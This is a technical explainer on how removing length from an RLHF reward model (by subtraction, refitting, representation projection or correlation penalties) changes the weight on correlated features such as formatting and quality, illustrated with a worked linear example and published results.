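# What happens to correlated features when one feature is removed from a model's reward or representation

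## Features, proxies and the places where a feature can be removed

Reward models are neural networks that score a language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements of which of two answers is better, then train the language model to give answers that score highly. A well-documented weakness of this method is that the scores also depend on attributes nobody meant to reward. The best-known is answer length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with answer length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, although the training data contained no explicit preference for length.

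A developer who sees such a figure will want to take length out of the reward, but length is correlated with other features. Longer answers have more room for lists and headings, and some are longer because they contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of the published evidence that language models can also write more when they are unsure, because they hedge. A correction aimed at length may therefore affect features that the developer wanted to keep. *CoLD* (2025), which presents a length correction for reward models that grade mathematical reasoning, also tests a length penalty on its own. Solutions became shorter but no more accurate, and in some cases accuracy fell. The paper's explanation is that the penalty may remove useful reasoning steps along with redundant ones.

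A correction can also go too far on length itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. It measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, first with concise correct answers (171 words on average) and then with padded ones (477 words). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against a preference for length, penalised the padded answers, sometimes so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

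A feature is any measurable attribute of an answer. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, and counts line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type. Here, length is the *target feature*, the one that the developer tries to remove, and every other feature is *off-target*. The *true reward* is what the developer wants the model to achieve, and usually nobody can measure it directly. Training instead optimises a score called the *proxy reward*. The question is whether the off-target features stay the same once the target is gone and training continues. In at least some RLHF experiments, length corrections have changed other features.

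### From preference data to a trained policy

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. The usual reward model turns them into scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to a difference in score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the labels.

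The adjustment works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the current scores fit the data. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each of the network's parameters increased, and the training program repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. The procedure doesn't refer to length or quality, but if longer answers won more often in the data, raising the scores of long answers lowers the loss, so the step will partly do that.

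*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of these problems across machine learning, gives several reasons why models often learn the unintended feature. The labels do not specify how to solve the task, and the unintended feature may be easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. Classifiers can also switch to another shortcut when a developer blocks the first. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, so an unwanted feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one no matter how large the sample is.

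The language model then trains against the finished reward model. In this role it is called a *policy*: a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability to every possible response. Training starts from a *reference policy*, and a penalty ties the new policy to it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Training maximises

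average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

where β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this expression has a known form. Writing p₀ for the reference policy and r for the proxy reward, it is

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

for a response y to a prompt x. With β at 1, a response that scores one point more than another has its relative odds multiplied by about 2.7. With β at 0.5 the factor is about 7.4. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula already contains something that matters for corrections: the policy responds to the whole score of a whole response, and a response brings all its features with it.

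### Correlation belongs to a distribution

People say that length and formatting "are correlated" as if this were a fact about the two features. It is a fact about a collection of responses. Take answers that are either long or short and that either contain lists or do not, and mix the four kinds in different proportions:

| | Long, lists | Long, no lists | Short, lists | Short, no lists | Correlation of length and lists |
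|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Lopsided set | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.6 |

The definitions of the features are the same in both rows, and so are the four kinds of answer. Only the proportions differ.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two sources of correlation between features, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds as its example. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the link between bird and background exists in the world itself. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, the link between bird and signature comes from the sampling. Better sampling would remove the second link but not the first. Much of the correlation between length and formatting is probably of the first kind, since a very short answer has no room for ten bullet points. Lamparth and colleagues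 expect length, formatting and style to be correlated in any natural set of responses.

The correlation between two features can also depend on how they are measured. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. Responses that a language model judged to endorse the poster's conduct were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. When the researchers instead measured sycophancy by each model's yes-or-no verdict in a separate query, they found no reliable link with length.

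Arguments about corrections often refer to two distributions. The *audit distribution* is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which a developer estimates and tests a correction. The *policy distribution* consists of the responses the model gives after training against the reward. This training changes how often each response occurs, so a correlation measured on the audit distribution may not hold on the policy distribution.

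### Two senses of "orthogonal"

Many methods of removal rest on *projection*. A neural network represents an input as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a vector h. If a unit vector p points in the direction that stands for length, then

h − (p · h) p

is what is left of h after removal of its component along p. With h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Fein and colleagues obtain p by averaging the network's internal vectors over verbose answers, averaging them over concise answers, taking the difference and scaling it to length one.

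The result of a projection is orthogonal to p, meaning at right angles to it. Statisticians also use "orthogonal" for features that are uncorrelated in data, but features can lie at right angles and still be correlated. If we plot each answer from the lopsided set above on a plane, with length on the horizontal axis (+1 for long, −1 for short) and lists on the vertical axis (+1 for lists, −1 for no lists), the axes are at right angles, yet the two features correlate at 0.6. Anyone who sees only the vertical coordinate can guess the horizontal one correctly four times out of five.

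Uncorrelated features can also have directions that are not orthogonal. In the same data, the quantity "lists minus 0.6 times length" measures how far an answer's formatting exceeds the amount expected from its length. Its covariance with length is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the two are uncorrelated, but its direction in the plane is (−0.6, 1), about 121 degrees from the length axis.

Both senses of orthogonality mean that an inner product is zero, but they use different inner products. Directions u and v are at right angles when u · v = 0. The features read off along them are uncorrelated when u · Σv = 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The two conditions agree for every pair of directions only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means the data spread equally in all directions. *CausalAdv* (2021) uses the second product, u · Σv, to link orthogonality to statistical independence,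 assuming that the representation is normally distributed. Without that assumption, uncorrelated features can still depend on each other in non-linear ways. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) points out that when the vectors are random variables, partial orthogonality is the same as partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for other variables.

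Even the geometric sense needs care inside a trained network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a network represents a feature and the direction along which a probe reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless the norms of both vectors are restricted. "The direction of the length feature" may therefore refer to either one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the directions that control whether a model refuses a request, found that intervening on one of two orthogonal directions changed how strongly the network represented the other.

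### Four places of removal

A developer can intervene on the finished reward, on the material that trains it, on the network's internal representation or on the training update.

*Subtraction* takes a multiple of the target feature away from the reward model's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. If the feature is length, the multiplier may be an estimate of how much the reward depends on length, or a fixed penalty per token that the developer sets by hand.

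*Refitting* means training the reward model again with the target feature unavailable, either because the developer has withheld it from the inputs or because answers with the feature are no longer more likely to be preferred in the data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) changes the data by weighting each preference pair, then retrains the reward model on the weighted pairs. For comparison, it also retrains the model with weights that depend only on how much longer the preferred answer is than the rejected one.

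*Erasure* changes the internal representation with the aim of preventing any linear predictor from recovering the target feature. One example is the projection of Fein and colleagues, which acts on the last internal vector before the layer that produces the score. If that layer is linear, with weights w, the projection amounts to subtracting (w · p)(p · h), a multiple of the probe's reading, from the score. A projection earlier in the network has no such simple equivalent, because later layers process what remains.

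*Gradient projection* removes one direction from each training update, so the parameters cannot move along that direction but can still move along all others. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) use a closely related method that removes chosen directions from a language model's internal activations to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behaviour.

### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Suppose the developer has removed length and claims that formatting is unaffected. The claim may concern the *coefficient* of formatting in a regression of the proxy reward on all the listed features together, over the audit distribution. This coefficient is the reward's *reliance* on formatting, and it depends on the distribution as well as on the reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured format preferences differently, by asking language models to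 rewrite answers with and without a given attribute, but also found that the results depended on the distribution. Over a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model they studied favoured only bold type among seven kinds of formatting. On requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. They also warn that a rewrite meant to alter one attribute may alter correlated attributes, and they told the rewriting models to keep overall length and content about the same.

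The claim may instead be about *behaviour*, here the average amount of formatting the policy uses after training. The *off-target drift* is the difference in this average between training on the corrected reward and training on the original one. Users of the language model encounter this drift but never see the coefficient.

Or it may concern *decodability*, which is how well a predictor can recover formatting from the internal representation. A perfectly decodable feature has no influence on the score if the last layer gives it no weight. It is also hard to establish that a feature has been removed in this sense. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides a representation into a part for one concept and a remainder, but acknowledges that in practice the remainder probably always contains some information about the concept.

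### The worked example

A small model with three features allows exact calculation for several of these operations. F1 is length, the target. F2 is another unwanted feature, which one can picture as heavy formatting. F3 is quality. All three are standardised, so each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the reference policy's responses, and a response with F1 = 1 is one standard deviation longer than average. Their correlations are:

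| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (length) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| F2 (other unwanted feature) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| F3 (quality) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rewards are

proxy reward = 1·F1 + 0.5·F2 + 1·F3

true reward = F3

and β is 1. A long, heavily formatted response of average quality (F1 = 1, F2 = 1, F3 = 0) gets 1.5 from the proxy and nothing from the true reward. A response of average length and formatting with F3 = 1 gets 1 from both. The proxy therefore ranks the worse response higher.

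The set-up follows one that Lamparth and colleagues use for their derivations. It has a single prompt and jointly normal features, and the audit distribution is the distribution of the reference policy's responses unless stated otherwise. Lamparth and colleagues do not offer it as an empirical model of RLHF, and real reward models are not linear in any short list of features. The zeros in the table are also an optimistic assumption, because they make length carry no information about quality, whereas the useful reasoning steps in *CoLD* suggest that it often carries some.

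## Subtracting a feature from a finished reward

The difficult part of subtraction is choosing what multiple of length to deduct from each answer's score. One can estimate this multiple from a regression on all the features together or on length alone, and the two methods give different rewards when the features are correlated.

### Reliance and the subtraction identity

Write F for the column of features (F1, F2, F3), r for the proxy reward and E for an average over the audit distribution. Reliance is the set of weights g for which g₁F1 + g₂F2 + g₃F3 comes closest to r in average squared error. The solution is

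g = G⁻¹ E[F r], where G = E[F Fᵀ]

G is the second-moment matrix of the features, so its entry in row i and column j is the average of Fi times Fj. For standardised features, G is the correlation matrix. If the features are raw counts, the feature list should also include a constant. Each entry of the vector E[F r] is the average of one feature times the reward.

In the worked example, E[F r] is (1.3, 1.1, 1). The 1.3 for length is the sum of 1 from the reward's weight on length and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from length's correlation with F2. Multiplying by G⁻¹ separates the two contributions and returns the weights in the proxy's formula, (1, 0.5, 1).

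Subtraction replaces r with r′ = r − g₁F1. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this sets the reliance on F1 to zero and leaves all the other coefficients as they were. The proof takes two lines:

g(r′) = G⁻¹ E[F r] − g₁ G⁻¹ E[F F1]

= (g₁, g₂, g₃) − g₁ (1, 0, 0) = (0, g₂, g₃)

The second line follows because E[F F1] is the first column of G, and G⁻¹ turns that column into the first column of the identity matrix. The result does not depend on the size of the correlation. In the example, the corrected reward is 0.5·F2 + 1·F3 whether length and formatting correlate at 0.1 or at 0.95.

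Lamparth and colleagues connect the operation to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard regression result. By this theorem, the coefficient of length in the joint regression equals the slope of the reward on the part of length that the other features cannot predict. Here that part is F1 − 0.6·F2. Its variance and its covariance with the reward are both 0.64, so the slope is 1. The coefficient therefore describes how the score varies with length among answers with the same formatting and quality.

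The proof also works for multiples other than g₁. Subtracting λ·F1 leaves the coefficients (1 − λ, 0.5, 1) for any λ, so a badly chosen multiple gives length the wrong coefficient but doesn't change those of the other listed features.

### What the identity needs

The coefficients are unique only if no feature is an exact combination of the others. If the features included the total number of words, the number inside lists and the number outside lists, G would have no inverse and infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit equally well. When length is nearly a combination of the other features, the coefficients are still unique, but the sampling variance of the length coefficient grows in proportion to 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in length that the other features explain. If formatting is the only feature correlated with length, a correlation of 0.6 multiplies the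 variance by about 1.6, and a correlation of 0.95 multiplies it by about 10.

The list must also contain every feature that is correlated with length and affects the reward. This is hard to achieve because quality is usually one of those features, and nobody can measure it directly. Suppose that length and quality correlated at 0.3 instead of 0, and that the developer could only measure length and formatting. The algebra would still hold for those two features, but the regression would give length a coefficient of about 1.47 instead of the reward's own weight of 1, because the coefficient would also include part of quality's effect. Subtracting it would leave the reward with a weight of about −0.47 on length.

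Finally, the coefficients are specific to the distribution on which the developer estimated them. Lamparth and colleagues call subtraction an associational operation because it removes a regression coefficient, which may not equal the change in score caused by lengthening an answer with everything else held fixed. Identifying that causal effect requires interventions or strong independence assumptions, which preference data do not supply.

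### Regressing on length alone

Many corrections use the single-feature slope, the coefficient from a regression of the reward on length and nothing else. In the worked example it is

1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3

so the developer deducts 1.3·F1 and the coefficients become (−0.3, 0.5, 1). The covariance of this reward with length is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. Someone who plotted scores against lengths would see no trend. But of two answers with equal formatting and equal quality, the one that is a standard deviation longer now scores 0.3 points less, and under the Bradley–Terry model the shorter one would win about 57% of comparisons. Over the whole set this penalty is invisible because longer answers tend to have more formatting, which earns back the same 0.3 points.

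| | Original reward | Reliance subtracted | Single-feature slope subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of length | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Coefficient of F2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient of quality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance with length | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Covariance with F2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Variance of the reward | 2.85 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

Both corrections reduce the covariance with F2 but leave its coefficient unchanged. Much of the original association between formatting and reward was due to length.

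### No correlation and no reliance

A reward does not rely on length if length's coefficient in the joint regression is zero, and it is uncorrelated with length if their covariance is zero. Once the reliance is removed, the remaining covariance is the sum, over the other features, of each feature's coefficient times its correlation with length. Removing the reliance also removes the correlation if this sum is zero. This happens when every other feature that is correlated with length has a coefficient of zero, or when the contributions cancel, as they would in the example if quality's correlation with length were −0.3.

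The choice matters even for a perfect reward model. Suppose again that length (F1) and quality (F3) correlate at 0.3, and that the model scores only quality, so r = F3. Its reliance on length is zero, so subtracting that reliance changes nothing. But its single-feature slope on length is 0.3, so removing the correlation turns the reward into F3 − 0.3·F1, which penalises length for no reason. Zero correlation is the right target only if the true reward is uncorrelated with length on the audit distribution.

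This method is practical because it requires only the length and score of each answer. Estimating how much the reward relies on length requires measuring everything that length might stand in for. If the regression omits some of those things, it gives a result between the two goals, as in the example with unmeasured quality.

### Non-linear rewards, scale and prompts

Lamparth and colleagues show that if a reward is exactly linear in the listed features, the regression returns the same weights on any distribution where no feature is redundant. But real rewards are not linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to fit the relation between length and score. The score rose almost linearly with length for short answers, rose more slowly for medium ones, and had only a weak, erratic relation to length for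 long ones.

In a simplified case, the score rises by one point per standard deviation of length up to the average length and stays flat beyond it. On a symmetric audit distribution, the regression coefficient is 0.5. After subtraction, the score rises by 0.5 per standard deviation among shorter answers and falls by 0.5 among longer ones. The coefficient on the whole audit set is zero, as the identity guarantees, but on a set of only long answers it is −0.5. Interactions have a similar effect. If formatting raises the score of a long answer more than that of a short one, the coefficients of both features can change with the mix of answers.

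Subtraction also changes the overall scale of the reward. In the worked example, the standard deviation falls from 1.69 to 1.12. Scale does not affect how the reward ranks answers, but it does affect training with a KL penalty, where a smaller reward at the same β acts like the original reward at a larger β. Lamparth and colleagues define a rescaled correction that restores the original spread. In the example, this multiplies the corrected reward by 1.51, which gives coefficients of (0, 0.75, 1.51). A developer can keep the off-target coefficients or the scale, but generally not both. Subtraction can also increase the spread. If the proxy had given F2 a weight of −1, the variance would have risen from 1.8 to 2, because length and formatting partly offset each other before the subtraction.

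A regression that pools all prompts can also introduce a length bias, because it uses differences in score between prompts. Those differences don't matter in training, where a language model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry training leaves them undetermined anyway. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 5, and a hard prompt has answers of 400 and 500 words that both score 3. The score doesn't depend on length within either prompt, but the pooled regression line falls by 0.6 points per 100 words. Subtracting it gives the longer answer to each prompt a bonus of 0.6 points over the shorter one.

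Lamparth and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the per-prompt average from the reward and from each feature before running the regression. The subtraction identity also holds for these centred coefficients. If a feature has a large pooled coefficient and a small centred one, the difference comes from variation between prompts, which the policy cannot exploit.

### Calibration by local regression

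A fixed length penalty serves neither goal exactly, because the developer does not estimate it from the reward. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with an estimate. They assume that a score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. Their simpler method subtracts from each response's score the average score of responses of similar length. It is hard to choose how similar the lengths should be, so their main method uses locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to a fixed fraction of the data, giving more weight to responses closer to that length. It then reduces the weight of responses that lie far from the fitted curve and refits, repeating this several times. Finally, it subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

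The result is a single-feature correction that can fit a curved relationship between length and reward. It aims for an average score of about zero at every length, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. In the worked example, the average reward at length F1 is 1.3·F1, so a perfect fit would again produce the coefficients (−0.3, 0.5, 1). Huang and colleagues assume that the difference in calibrated reward between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths, which would justify the correction. In the example, formatting violates this assumption if the calibrated reward is supposed to keep the formatting term. Quality also violates it wherever longer answers are better on average.

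The method needs no labels or training, and it improved most of the scores Huang and colleagues examined. They tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how accurately a reward model picks the better one. Across 33 reward models, the average gain was 3.11 points, compared with 2.93 for neighbourhood averaging and 2.18 for a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. Individual results ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22. Models with a stronger preference for length gained more. Applying the fixed penalty before the calibration reduced the average gain to 2.29.

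They also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models, and the calibrated rankings agreed better with human and GPT-4 preferences. In a third experiment, they labeled preference data with calibrated scores and trained language models on the labels. This raised the length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations of language model and reward model.

These are real improvements, but accuracy measures the net effect on rankings. It can rise even if the reward now penalises length among responses with equal formatting, as long as the original preference for length lowered accuracy more than the penalty does. The regression also pools all prompts, and Fein and colleagues later found that the calibrated scores still depended on length within prompts.

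### Probes on the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues remove a length direction from the network's internal vectors rather than regressing the reward on length. They estimate this direction from pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics question, one concise and one padded. They say they want length to make no difference when correctness is fixed, and that they are not asking for a reward that is neutral to length overall. This is close to the goal of no reliance, but uses matched pairs instead of a list of control variables.

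Their results on RewardBench 2 show how the goals differ. In an older model that favoured long answers, removing the direction cut the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. In an AllenAI model that penalised padding, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The second result is a failure if the goal is no correlation, but that model's accuracy on mathematics questions with padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones hardly changed.

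The subtraction identity applies to the probe's reading, which may differ from measured length. When a language model pads an answer, it adds explanations and context as well as words, and the probe's direction may reflect some of each. Suppose the reading is F1 + 0.4·F2. Subtracting it once from the worked example's reward gives the coefficients (0, 0.1, 1). This removes the weight on length, but it also reduces the weight on formatting from 0.5 to 0.1.

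Fein and colleagues divide biases into simple ones, which one or a few directions capture well enough to correct, and complex ones, which are hard to correct this way. They count length, position and the penalty on uncertainty as simple. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the five models preferred it to a wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. Removing the uncertainty direction brought the penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points in every model.

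Sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues measured as agreement with an answer suggested by the user, is one of the complex biases. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, removing the agreement direction from the AllenAI model reduced its agreement with wrong suggestions only from 55.4% to 52.4%, but its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 78.0% to 19.6%. The direction evidently carried useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that complex biases are hard to correct because unwanted features are correlated with quality and with each other.

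A correction that helps at one strength can do harm at a higher one. In one test, the researchers used reward models to select low, medium or high as the stated confidence of an answer, and measured how well the selection tracked correctness. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the rank correlation from 0.182 to 0.386, but removing them at one and a half times full strength lowered it to 0.008. For the AllenAI model, removal helped at half strength but did harm at full strength.

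Evidence on off-target features is limited, because Fein and colleagues do not report how removing one direction affected the biases they had not targeted, such as whether the length correction changed the penalty on uncertainty. Overall accuracy cannot reveal such changes reliably, because it can stay the same when two biases change in opposite ways. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, as did removing the length, position, uncertainty and confidence directions together. This loss was within the five points the researchers had set as acceptable. Reward scales changed much more than accuracy. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the uncertainty direction shrank the average gap between better and worse answers from 10.68 to 7.64, although accuracy rose slightly.

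### Fitted curves and edited neurons

Zhao and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model and train a second, much smaller network to predict its scores from length alone. They present this as an advance on linear corrections and count Huang and colleagues' calibration among them, although its local regression can also fit a curve. The larger difference is that Zhao and colleagues keep training the reward model on the preference data instead of subtracting the fitted curve. They add a penalty on the correlation between the model's scores and the curve, and alternate between updating the model and updating the curve. They aim to bring the correlation to zero, but the model's other coefficients can change during this training, so the subtraction identity gives no guarantee.

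On the test data for a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 80.05% to 71.22% where the preferred answer was the longer one and rose from 58.72% to 67.39% where it was the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.83% to 69.00%. Zhao and colleagues regard the more even accuracy as a sign of less bias, since the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs and a preference for length therefore inflates overall accuracy. That is reasonable if annotators favoured length for its own sake, but if some of the longer answers won because they contained more, part of the drop reflects a poorer ability to identify better answers.

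*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* corrects several biases at once inside the network. The method finds neurons whose activations correlate strongly with attributes such as length and suppresses those signals whenever the model scores an answer. It edits fewer than 2% of the neurons. The paper reports that the edited models were less sensitive to several unwanted features and did no worse elsewhere on reward-model benchmarks. Language models trained on preference data labelled by small edited reward models performed about as well as those trained on labels from a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model.

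Selecting neurons by their correlation with one attribute is more like the single-feature regression than the joint one, because a neuron that responds to formatting will also correlate with length. The bias signals were mostly in early layers, so changing those neurons also changes everything the later layers compute from them. In this case, the effect on the coefficients of other features has to be measured because it can't be derived algebraically.

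## Training again with the feature left out

When a reward model is refitted without length on the same labels, the labels still depend on length, and training will use any other feature that helps to predict them. Refitting looks more thorough than subtraction only because the model can't give length itself a weight.

### How another feature absorbs the effect

Suppose the labels are numerical scores equal to the worked example's proxy reward, and the new model is a linear function of F2 and F3 only. Length splits into a part that F2 predicts and a remainder e:

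F1 = 0.6·F2 + e

The remainder is uncorrelated with F2 and F3. Putting this into the formula for the labels gives

label = 1·F1 + 0.5·F2 + 1·F3 = (0.5 + 0.6 × 1)·F2 + 1·F3 + e

Neither remaining feature helps to predict e, so the best fit is 1.1·F2 + 1·F3. The coefficient of formatting (F2) has more than doubled because it now includes part of the effect of length. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Between two answers of equal quality, one with a standard deviation more formatting would now win 75% of comparisons, compared with 62% after subtracting the reliance. The new reward still rises with length, but their covariance is 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66, about half the original 1.3.

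With more features, the new coefficients are

new coefficients = old coefficients + g₁ · d

where g₁ is the weight of length in the labels and d is the set of coefficients from a regression of length on all the retained features together. Absorption therefore needs two conditions. The labels must depend on length once the other features are accounted for, and the retained features must predict length in the training data. If the developer first subtracts the length term from the labels, refitting returns 0.5 for F2. Changing the data so that length and formatting no longer correlate also prevents absorption.

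The second condition concerns the retained features as a group, because a feature's coefficient can change even when that feature is uncorrelated with length. If formatting and quality correlated at 0.3, and quality remained uncorrelated with length, the regression of length on both would give 0.66·F2 − 0.20·F3. Refitting would raise the weight on formatting to 1.16 and lower the weight on quality to 0.80. If instead quality correlated with length at 0.3 but not with formatting, its weight would rise to 1.3. A network can compute non-linear functions of its inputs, so a feature can absorb the effect of length through any statistical dependence, even at zero correlation.

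Preference labels change the size of the coefficients but not their relative sizes. If each pair consists of two independent responses, the remainder e acts as noise in the comparisons, and Bradley–Terry training fits noisier comparisons with smaller coefficients. In the worked example, the coefficients are about 0.9 for F2 and 0.8 for quality, and their ratio is still 1.1.

### The path of gradient descent

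Let all weights start at zero, and let the loss be half the average squared difference between label and prediction. The difference itself is the residual. At each step, gradient descent changes the weight of feature j by

step size × E[Fj · residual]

which is the covariance of the feature with whatever the model has not yet explained. At the start the residual is the whole label, so the covariances are (1.3, 1.1, 1). The first step for F2 is proportional to 1.1 whether or not the model has access to length.

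After that the two cases differ. F2's covariance with the residual is 1.1 − 0.6·w₁ − w₂ if length is available and 1.1 − w₂ if it isn't. The term 0.6·w₁ is the part of F2's association with the labels that length has already explained. With a step size of 0.01, the weights develop as follows:

| Steps | Length | F2, length available | F2, length withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
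| 50 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Even with length available, the weight on F2 temporarily rises above 0.5, then falls back as the weight on length approaches 1. Without length, the weight on F2 does not fall back. The weight on quality changes in the same way in both cases because quality is uncorrelated with the other two features.

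A developer could also keep length as an input and freeze its weight at zero. The term 0.6·w₁ is then zero at every step, so F2 follows the right-hand column exactly. In a linear model, freezing a weight at zero and dropping the feature are the same thing. If the developer freezes the weight at some other value c, F2 ends at

0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − c)

F2 stays at 0.5 only when c = 1, the weight of length in the labels. The result therefore depends on when the developer removes length. Training with length and then deleting its term gives 0.5·F2 + F3, while removing length before training gives 1.1·F2 + F3.

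The same calculation applies when a developer subtracts length from a finished reward and then resumes training on the old labels. Just after the subtraction, the weights are (0, 0.5, 1), as the subtraction identity guarantees, and the residual is F1. If the weight on length stays frozen at zero, the weight on F2 rises to 0.88 after 100 steps and tends to 1.1. If the weight on length is free to move, it returns to 1, which undoes the correction.

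### Penalising the correlation during training

Length is hard to withhold from a real reward model, because a network that reads the whole answer can infer its length. An alternative is to leave the input unchanged and penalise the correlation between score and length during training.

In the linear case this penalty has a simple solution. Suppose training minimises the average squared error plus k times the squared covariance between score and length. The cheapest way to reduce the covariance is to move the score along F1, so the optimum has the form r − a·F1, with

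a = 1.3 · k / (1 + k)

As k grows, a approaches 1.3, the single-feature slope, and the coefficients approach (−0.3, 0.5, 1), the same as after subtracting that slope. F2 takes on none of the weight removed from length, because a negative weight on length can cancel the covariance that formatting introduces. At k ≈ 3.3, a equals 1 and the penalty exactly removes the model's reliance on length. At larger values of k, the model penalises length among answers with equal formatting and quality.

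In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model of this kind with two output layers, or heads, on one network. The sum of the two heads has to fit the preference labels. One penalty pushes the length head's correlation with answer length towards 1 and the quality head's towards 0. Another pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality head as the reward.

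If the length head correlates perfectly with length, then up to an additive constant it equals a·F1 and the quality head equals r − a·F1. The quality head is uncorrelated with length only if a = 1.3, so the ideal solution is again to subtract F1 times its single-feature slope. This also holds for Bradley–Terry training, because the two heads still add up to the original reward and so fit the labels just as well.

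The right-angle penalty can conflict with this solution. In the coordinates of the worked example, the heads are (1.3, 0, 0) and (−0.3, 0.5, 1), and their inner product is −0.39 rather than the zero that right angles require. Chen and colleagues trained the whole network, so its internal representation could change until both conditions held. If the representation were fixed and its features correlated, the two conditions would generally be incompatible.

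Chen and colleagues trained on 22,065 preference pairs. On test data, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 for an ordinary reward model to 0.008 for the quality head. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, though it fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where the preferred answer was longer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where it was shorter. The penalty therefore removed the correlation with little loss of accuracy, but it's unclear from these results whether the quality head penalises length at fixed quality, as the linear solution would if other rewarded features correlate with length.

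*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticises such penalties because Pearson's coefficient captures only linear relations. The paper's method instead penalises mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent. An auxiliary network is trained to predict the unwanted attribute, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's last internal vectors for the two answers. Training alternates between improving this network and changing the reward model to make the attribute harder to predict from the vectors. The penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information only to the extent that the auxiliary network predicts well.

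With jointly normal features, this stronger condition leads to the same reward. A representation independent of length can keep quality and F2 − 0.6·F1, the formatting beyond what length predicts. The best linear score from these two is

0.5·(F2 − 0.6·F1) + F3 = −0.3·F1 + 0.5·F2 + F3

The methods can differ when relations are non-linear, but both are meant to produce a reward that is not associated with length. As with subtraction, that is the wrong goal if the true reward is associated with length.

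Combining a penalty with a model that has no access to length gives yet another result. In the example, the covariance with length is then 0.6·w₂, and the only way to make it zero is to give formatting no weight at all:

| Treatment | Length | F2 | Quality | Covariance with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Reliance subtracted | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Full penalty, length available | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
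| Length withheld | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Length withheld, full penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

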